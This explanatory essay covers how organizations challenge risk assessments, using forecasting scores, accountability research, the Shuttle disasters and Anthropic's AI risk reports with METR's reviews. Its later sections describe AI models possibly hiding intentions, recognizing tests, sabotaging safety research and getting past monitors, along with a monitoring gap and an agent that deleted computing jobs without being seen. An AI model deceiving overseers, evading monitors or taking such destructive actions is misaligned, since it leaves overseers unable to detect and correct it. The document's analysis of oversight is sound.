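The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some tournaments also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score but leaves percentage differences between scores the same.

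Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course that took less than an hour. Over four years of tournaments, people who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those of people who did not. Base rates and comparison classes contributed most to the gain. Practice and cognitive ability also helped, largely independently of the training.

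An improvement of 10 percent would lower a forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.18, a useful but modest gain. It is not comparable with the 61 percent reduction in the tribe experiment, which used a different measure of error and whose participants made an unusually large mistake that was easy to correct. The tournament provides more convincing evidence about real forecasting because it used real events and lasted four years.

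Agencies have also tried combining many analysts' forecasts. In a 2018 study, forecasts from a classified prediction market were considerably more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel and his co-authors cited this result with approval that year, but Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat skeptical about whether the market had done better and whether the wisdom of crowds was the reason.

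*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding probability forecasts to scenario planning, red-team analysis and other established techniques. The paper does not test this combination, but adding forecasts would make the techniques much easier to test. An agency could randomly assign some teams to hold a red-team exercise, ask every team for probabilities before and after, and compare Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The same design could test whether using language models as critics improves accuracy, which the Korean experiment did not test.

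### Judgments that can seldom be scored

The Brier score is almost useless for checking estimates of rare catastrophes. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the expected score is:

expected score = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can affect only the last term, the penalty for being wrong. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 and a company puts it at one in a million. That estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but its expected penalty is only about 0.000001. An estimate of 60 percent when the true chance is 70 percent carries an expected penalty of 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large. A risk team could therefore earn an excellent score by declaring every catastrophe impossible.

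Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events are easier to score. The managers of a chemical plant could forecast how many safety valves will fail their next inspection, or whether an outside inspector will find a serious fault this year. If these forecasts prove too optimistic, there is good reason to distrust the managers' estimate of how likely a major leak is. Accurate forecasts would be only mildly reassuring, since people can be good at predicting routine faults without knowing how several might combine.

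An organization can also check whether its estimates are consistent, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. In experiments that Mandel published in 2005, students' estimates of the chance of a terrorist attack by al-Qaeda and of one by others added up to an average of 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. A risk team can likewise compare its overall estimate with the sum of its estimates for each kind of disaster.

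If the overall estimate and the separate estimates don't match, it is harder to know which to correct than in the tribe experiment. There, the total had to be 100 percent, so the answers clearly had to come down. The total risk of disaster has no such fixed value. The overall estimate may be too low because people forgot some causes, or the separate estimates may be too high because naming each cause made it vivid. Scaling the separate estimates down to fit the overall one could therefore hide a risk.

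Averaging several people's estimates is also more complicated when the probabilities are very small. If one assessor says one in 1,000 and another says one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000, which hardly reflects how low the second estimate is. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 32,000. Because the two results differ sixteenfold, the organization should choose a method before anyone sees the estimates. Neither method corrects a bias that everyone shares, as happened on the team with which Kahneman was writing a textbook.

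When outcomes are too rare to score, reviewers can grade the reasoning instead. American agencies do this using the standards in the 2007 directive, such as whether an analysis separates evidence from assumptions. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that this approach assumes graders apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Its two experiments found practical limits on how reliably people can apply the standards, although the paper still describes them as promising. An organization that grades its risk assessments this way should have at least two people grade each one separately. If their grades often disagree, a high grade may depend more on who graded the assessment than on its quality.

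## Independence, incentives and the duty to respond

Grading an assessment's reasoning can expose its faults, as can a pre-mortem or a red team's critique. These techniques help only if the organization then changes the assessment or has a good reason for leaving it alone.

An objection can fail to change an assessment in four ways. People may not voice it, as when Klein's audience kept quiet about the odd agenda. Those with power may not take it in, as happened to the Israeli sergeant who warned about Hamas. They may agree and then do nothing, like most of the game developers. Or they may deal with it once and forget it, so nobody notices when events start to prove it right.

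Improving a stage that already works well gains very little. If a sound objection has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of three stages but only a 10 percent chance at the fourth, it changes the assessment about 7 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Making the three good stages perfect raises this to 10 percent, while improving the bad one to 50 percent raises it to 36 percent. A company whose staff already speak freely would therefore gain little from another exercise that encourages them to do so.

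### Effective challenge in banking

American bank regulators have tried to define what a critic needs in order to change anything. Banks use mathematical models to set loan terms, value investments and decide how much capital to hold, and a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) The term means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It has three conditions:

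- **Incentives.** Critics have more reason to look for faults if they are separate from the people who built the model, and if pay and company culture reward them for it.
- **Competence.** Critics need enough technical knowledge to analyze the model.
- **Influence.** Critics need formal authority, standing among their colleagues and support from senior managers, or nobody will act on what they find.

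A critic is of little use if they lack expertise, have a stake in the result, or are ignored. At a chemical company, an outside accountant may have no stake in a low risk rating but know nothing about valves. The plant's own engineer knows the valves but may lose a bonus if production stops. A consultant could have the expertise and no stake in the rating, but write a report that nobody reads.

The regulators also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on a model's users to criticize the model. Users focus on whatever affects their own results, and they are less likely to dispute an error in their favor. Nearly everyone in an organization has the same incentive in a risk assessment, because a low rating lets the work continue.

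On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new definition, critics need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. Independence has replaced incentives in the definition, which does not mention pay, although the regulators still mention conflicts of interest elsewhere. Independence is easier to see on an organization chart than incentives are, but a reviewer in a separate department may still own the company's shares or hope for a job in the department under review.

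The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They based the guidance on supervisory experience and industry comments, which are weaker support than a comparison of banks with and without effective challenge would be. Still, the three conditions are useful for examining decisions that went wrong.

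### The engineers' doubts about Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers on the conference call disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. The managers then withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. The officials who gave the final approval did not know that the company had first advised against launching. A seal failed during the launch, and all seven people on board died.

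The engineers had a stronger case than they managed to present. The discussion centered on flights with damaged seals, and those had occurred in both warm and cold weather. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern much clearer:

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 0.3 percent. An independent analyst with the full record could have calculated this in minutes. But the procedure made the engineers prove in one evening that the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

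Columbia's engineers had more time but even less influence. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit, but the managers running the mission saw no need and had the request withdrawn. One engineer wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers. Without pictures, the engineers could not show that the damage was serious, and the managers took the lack of proof as reassurance. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

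NASA had also failed to act on an earlier warning. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers asked for a study of the cause but did not classify the event as an anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They launched two more missions before the study was finished, and the second was Columbia's.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged the attitudes of Shuttle managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". It had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, because the Challenger inquiry had criticized a "silent safety" system that lacked resources, staff, independence and authority. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that NASA had since cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick's publication that the program "should not be deciding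 its own margins".

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. According to the recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. Only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards, so managers who were behind schedule couldn't waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, keep the hazard reports and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Under these rules, the managers who wanted to keep flying could not have decided on their own how to classify the foam strike of October 2002.

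NASA followed much of this advice, with mixed results. BTW Media reports that the agency created independent engineering capacity, and that an outside task group judged it to have met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The next flight, in July 2005, still shed a large piece of foam, and NASA stopped launches again. In June 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety formally opposed the following launch because more foam might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight returned safely. He had reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged.

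Griffin may have been right or just lucky, but he made the decision knowing about the objection and gave a reason for rejecting it, which had not happened with Challenger. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is only weak evidence that the reforms made it safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

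### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Many organizations respond to a disaster by making people answer for their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. It helps only when people know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know.

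Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 people and four political issues, including the death penalty. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position, and the researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Calling the death penalty barbaric scored 1, and weighing the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

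People who knew their audience's political views moved their own opinions closer to those views. People who didn't know them and had not yet taken a position thought in more complex and self-critical ways, apparently to anticipate objections from any direction. Those who had already taken a position thought mainly about how to defend it.

These were political opinions with no right answer, and complex thinking isn't always accurate. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite other experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by nearly useless information, or became too cautious in general. The workplace adds another difficulty, since employees usually know what their bosses want. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them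 to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

A risk assessor normally knows that the chief executive hopes for a low rating. The organization can make the assessor's audience less predictable by announcing at the start that a reviewer will question the assessor, then choosing that reviewer at random from people with different views once the draft is finished. This takes few resources, but it would probably work much less well after the organization has announced a launch date, because the assessor would then be defending a commitment.

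Tough questioning at that stage can even do harm. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board.

### How people can game the techniques

People who understate a risk deliberately can follow every procedure and still get the rating they want. A project's sponsor can offset an uplift, for example, by lowering the base estimate. Suppose that an honest base estimate is £100 million, the uplift is 60 percent, and the funders will pay no more than £120 million. The honest corrected estimate, £160 million, is too high. The sponsor can solve for the number to submit instead:

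submitted estimate = desired total ÷ (1 + uplift)

This gives £75 million, which the uplift turns into £120 million. If the project then costs £160 million, its overrun on the submitted estimate is 113 percent. If funders raise the uplift to 113 percent, the sponsor will submit about £56 million next time, and the total will again be £120 million. But the higher uplift will also turn an honest sponsor's £100 million estimate into £213 million, and that sponsor will lose the funding.

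The funders can avoid this problem by leaving the sponsor's estimate out of the calculation, for example by using the cost per kilometer of similar railways. Risk ratings have the same weakness. If reviewers multiply every stated probability by ten, an assessor who wants a final figure of one in a million can write one in ten million.

A manager who has to appoint a devil's advocate can pick someone inexperienced, overworked or eager to please. Suppose an assessment has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, which a strong critic would find 60 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. If the strong critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15 percent. If the weak critic finds nothing, it is still about 28 percent. In both cases the company can truthfully say that a devil's advocate found no serious flaw. A board could test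 the critic by planting a few known errors in a copy of the draft assessment and counting how many the critic catches.

A pre-mortem can easily be held too late. Once managers have promised customers a launch date, a session can still produce a long list of risks, but the participants have a commitment to defend. The board should ask when the session took place and what changed as a result. If nothing changed, it should also ask what findings would have delayed the launch.

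In each of these cases, the person who wants approval controls a choice that someone else should make. An independent reviewer could set the base estimate, choose the critic and schedule the session. This won't stop a determined liar who also controls the evidence, but it makes it harder to understate the risk and gives more people a chance to notice.

### What the remedies cost and how well they work

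The four remedies below address different stages, so an organization may need more than one.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous input | People don't voice objections | Low | Mostly indirect, with one discouraging small experiment |
| Separate reporting line | Decision-makers don't hear objections | High, because it needs permanent staff and its own budget | Accident inquiries and regulators' experience |
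| Required written reply | Nobody answers objections | Moderate, perhaps a few hours per objection | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| Later scoring | People forget objections and predictions | Low, but results can take years | A large forecasting experiment |

Anonymous input is the easiest option to set up and can reveal that people disagree, but it is less useful for settling the disagreement because an anonymous critic can't easily answer questions or produce more evidence. In a small team, colleagues may also guess who wrote the objection. In the Korean experiment, passing on objections through an AI made junior members feel less safe. Collecting doubts anonymously and having a respected person adopt the serious ones may work better.

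A separate reporting line lets a critic reach senior leaders without going through the managers under review. For an AI developer, this means checking whom its safety reviewers report to. Tetlock and Mellers point to evidence that more independent central banks are better at managing the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, though monetary policy is very different from judging valves or software. They also warn that intelligence analysts who answer only to one another may start to write only for one another. Independent reviewers of a chemical plant would likewise need to spend time there to stay in touch with the people who know how it works.

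A required reply should state whether the assessment's author accepts the objection, what will change, and what evidence supports any refusal. Someone other than the author should decide whether the reply is good enough. Replies must also be due before approval, because later ones tend to defend a decision already made. Answering 30 objections at two hours each would take 60 hours, which is little work for a decision that could kill people. On the night before Challenger's launch, a single page would have been enough to give the final decision-makers both Thiokol's original advice and its reversal.

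Scoring forecasts later, once outcomes are known, has the best evidence. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, or for both equally. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores, which range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

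| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |

Forecasters who were accountable to nobody scored 0.41, but the researchers recruited them differently and did not randomly assign them, so some of that gap may reflect differences in the forecasters themselves. The advantage of accountability for accuracy over accountability for reasoning grew during the tournament, probably because forecasters learned from their results, which arrived about three times a month.

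Forecasters held accountable for their reasoning were more persuasive than those held accountable only for accuracy. Other forecasters changed their predictions 10.6 percent of the time they read an explanation from the reasoning group, compared with 8.2 percent for the accuracy group. When readers changed their predictions, they became more accurate 85 percent of the time. This favors holding people accountable for both in an organization where they have to persuade one another, since the group accountable for both was nearly as persuasive as the reasoning group and nearly as accurate as the accuracy group.

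People can also game a score. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers adjusted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. A risk team could fill its record with easy predictions or call its misses "almost right". Someone outside the team should choose the questions and write down in advance what will count as a correct answer.

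Scoring only missed dangers would produce more false alarms unless people also got better at telling real dangers from false ones. A fair record counts both misses and false alarms. It can also protect dissenters, who may suffer for an unpopular warning long before anyone knows whether it was right.

Scoring can test many of the objections to a one-in-a-million rating, even though it can't settle whether the rating was correct. If an engineer at the chemical company doubts that two valves will fail independently, the company can record a prediction that both will show the same fault at one of the next ten inspections. It should also write down who will check, and what will happen to the rating if the engineer is right.

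## How AI developers have had their risk assessments challenged

In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of its own risks with two critiques, one by its staff and one by the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic knew of no other developer that had produced such an assessment. It has since released two broader risk reports, in February and August 2026, and METR has reviewed part of the first. Most of the public evidence on how such challenges go therefore comes from one company, which may not be typical.

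### The 2025 pilot report on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, call the exercise practice for assessments that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. They asked whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. They rated the risk very low but not negligible, mainly for three reasons:

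- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

They also examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and argued that each added little risk. Anthropic (2025) gave both groups of reviewers the complete text and asked whether its redactions were appropriate.

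| Reader | Text of the report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Complete | Internal evidence beyond the report |
| METR | Complete | The internal team's draft review, sample test data, written answers and interviews |
| Anthropic's technical staff | Complete | What they knew from their own work |
| Public | Redacted | Published test results |

Both groups accepted the rating but doubted parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticisms, and the exercise led Anthropic to revise its list of threats and change some of its training practices.

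METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a key assumptions check led by an outside reviewer. Besides commenting on a draft, METR listed the assumptions it expected the risk assessment to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

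Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning.

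METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed. It arranged interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, but completed only one before publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. If one employee in five had known of an error, though, a single interview would have had an 80 percent chance of missing it.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. The drop from 23 issues to 12 understates how many Anthropic resolved, because some of the remaining 12 were new. Three significant issues remained:

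- The model might pursue bad goals without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- It might recognize tests and behave well in them, without any sign of this in its reasoning.
- Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It defined a significant issue as one that makes a claim uncertain without affecting the main conclusion. Only a critical issue would have been likely to change that conclusion, and METR listed none.

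The first two issues are more serious together than they look separately, because several of Anthropic's arguments rest on the premise that the model can't hide its intentions, and both issues cast doubt on it. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That judgment was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes harder to justify as models become more capable.

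METR's independence had limits too. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, though Anthropic made no changes. METR could not directly verify some of the figures it received, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models.

### A conclusion that METR accepted and an argument it rejected

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered, among other catastrophic risks, whether AI could speed up dangerous technologies by automating the work of scientists and engineers. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR reviewed this section and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

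Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model was one of the main problems. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

That last error may sound trivial, but it can matter in a small survey. Suppose that 20 researchers receive a questionnaire asking whether the model could replace them, 19 answer "no" and one leaves the question blank. If the blank counts as a "no", the result is zero out of 20, which is compatible with up to 14 percent of all researchers thinking "yes". If the blank was really a "yes", the upper limit rises to 22 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

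A larger sample would not solve the problem if people misjudge how AI affects their own work. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions about this effect. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Employees rating their own company's risk may also have reasons to prefer a particular answer.

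METR's broader objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If AI did 80 percent of the work in almost no time and people did the other 20 percent at their usual pace, projects would finish five times as fast. Every researcher could still truthfully say that the model could not replace them, so a survey about replacement would miss most of the danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests had since suggested that the model couldn't automate research in a key field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR therefore based its agreement on evidence that Anthropic had not given. The result is easy to misread, since a headline could accurately say either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that METR found Anthropic's case inadequate.

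METR later published a second version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the conclusion lacked adequate support. METR advised readers to rely on the original review. Keeping both versions was a good idea. In the pilot, Anthropic fixed many faults before publication, which improved the report, but the public learned only how many faults METR had found.

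Anthropic's August report included a more direct measure, a test called CoBench, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). CoBench measures how often a model can identify the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8 percent, and the company thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The test fits METR's request for other evidence that could give earlier warning, though METR's review may not have prompted it, and the 85 percent mark is still Anthropic's own judgment.

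### The contractors nobody had considered

The August report corrected an error that no reviewer had publicly raised. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to Claude and rated its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

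A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the lack of warnings did not show that there was nothing to flag. The February report appeared while the gap was still open and, in Anthropic's words, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now says its rating for that period should have been low instead of very low.

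Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from contractors whose job was to try to make the model misbehave.
- 62 came from other contractors.

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from contractors doing the adversarial work. A few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but staff found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

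The review is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a role in adversarial testing would have suited them. Staff only sampled the transcripts from that testing, and by the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts are compatible with misuse in up to 10 percent of the group, or about 38 transcripts. The 133 million exchanges also average about 2,700 per person, so someone could have learned a lot from many short conversations. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous transcripts.

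Finding this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about. In effect, it raised its estimate of P(not A), the chance that its safety argument is flawed. That increase seems more important than the small change in the rating. A red team could have studied the classifiers' accuracy for months without noticing that they were never applied to a whole group of users. Comparing served requests with logged ones, as in the pre-mortem example, might have revealed the gap.

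METR's review of the February report covered only automated research, so it could not have caught the error. This is a general problem with reviewing only one section of a report, especially if the company chooses the section.

### The contested rating for misalignment

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low. This is the risk that a model would act against its developer's wishes in a setting where it could do serious harm. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In a later document on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic kept the rating at low for the same reason.

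Allowing for a flawed argument in this way is sensible, but Mowshowitz points out that the labels seem to have no strict definition. A reader can't tell whether moving from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk medium, and without numbers it is hard to know how far apart the two judgments are.

Mowshowitz's most specific criticism concerns monitoring. Part of Anthropic's case is that a model attempting something harmful would try more than once, and that staff would notice at least one attempt. If monitors check a share s of the traffic at random, the chance that they check at least one of k attempts is:

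1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the implications for cybersecurity, one monitor checked 25 percent of potentially significant actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The monitor would have a 94 percent chance of checking at least one of ten attempts at the first rate, but only a 2 percent chance at the second, where it would take about 350 attempts to reach a 50 percent chance.

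Coverage is better for the most common agents, because another monitor reads all of their output that includes extended reasoning. But checking an action doesn't guarantee that anyone recognizes it as harmful. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic filters the monitors' warnings before people see them, and in two tests this filter also removed most of the correct warnings. The claim that staff would notice at least one attempt is therefore much stronger for some kinds of use than for others.

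Anthropic let an outsider test this premise. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around the monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, which could mean that the main weaknesses are known. The report also describes an incident involving an agent that the monitoring system did not cover. The agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of it only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

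Other failures bear on the question METR raised in 2025. Anthropic found that training had again exposed models' chains of thought to the process that calculated their rewards. It estimated that this affected at least 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and at least 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. The company had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks. That assumption has failed more than once, so it needs checking in every report, even if the latest answer is reassuring.

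### A Claude model reviews the August report

Claude Mythos 5, one of the models assessed in the August report, reviewed a draft of the report, and Anthropic included the review. According to The Next Web, Claude could search internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

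Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest. It judged the section it reviewed to be candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- The report relied on a method of keeping certain material out of training data, although the method had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the data.
- Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

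Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report without doing so, and with the incident still redacted. Claude also disclosed in its review that senior people had argued for and against raising the misalignment rating, which helps readers judge how settled the rating was.

The three criticisms are more useful than the favorable verdict. A person can check whether a data filter failed, regardless of who pointed it out. An honest model would call a fair report candid, but a deceptive model that wanted people to relax might do the same. If both are about equally likely to write that verdict, the verdict is almost no evidence of which kind wrote it. The deceptive model might also include a few modest criticisms to seem impartial.

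Claude could search the company's records directly, an advantage over METR, which had to ask for particular documents. Human reviewers would struggle to do the same in 24 minutes, or even in 24 days. However, a human reviewer with the same access would not share the model's blind spots, so one could check the other. The review was also poorly timed. A review that takes less than half an hour can be done weeks before publication, when the company still has time to act on the findings.

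### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.
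3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.
5. Anthropic publishes the report and discloses where it has redacted text.

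Critics are thus guaranteed a role in the process, and their comments reach people above the chief executive. But the policy allows Anthropic to use the comments to improve the report without requiring it to, and nobody has to answer objections in writing. The board and the Trust normally receive the comments after the decision, although both must approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

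A full outside review is compulsory only when two conditions are met:

| | Readers of the public version can judge the conclusions | Redactions prevent readers from judging them |
|---|---|---|
| No model has passed the threshold for automated AI research | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| A model has passed the threshold | Not compulsory | Compulsory |

A model passes the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed, so the duty to get an outside review depends on the company's own assessment of automated research. METR found Anthropic's February argument on the same subject inadequate. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold, it will not be required to get the review that might expose the mistake.

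The second condition is harder for one person to control. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare the redactions too extensive. At least 200 employees also receive the complete report and can object.

The Trust can demand an outside review whether or not these conditions apply, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers to the policy on April 29 (Anthropic, 2026). The August report was the first since then, and the Trust had not asked for a review of it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should request one next time, which seems right because Anthropic had just corrected an old rating and disagreed internally about a new one.

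The policy requires outside reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous AI abilities, including how such tests can mislead. A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information.

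The timing favors the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and Trust, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

Under the policy, staff can also report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That check does not cover whether the risk ratings were right. In February, Anthropic could have followed every step and still published the wrong rating, because nobody had thought about the contractors. GovAI, a research organization on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on what it says about itself.

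### Other developers and the law

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of senior safety staff reviewed the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The safety group could ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but didn't have to.

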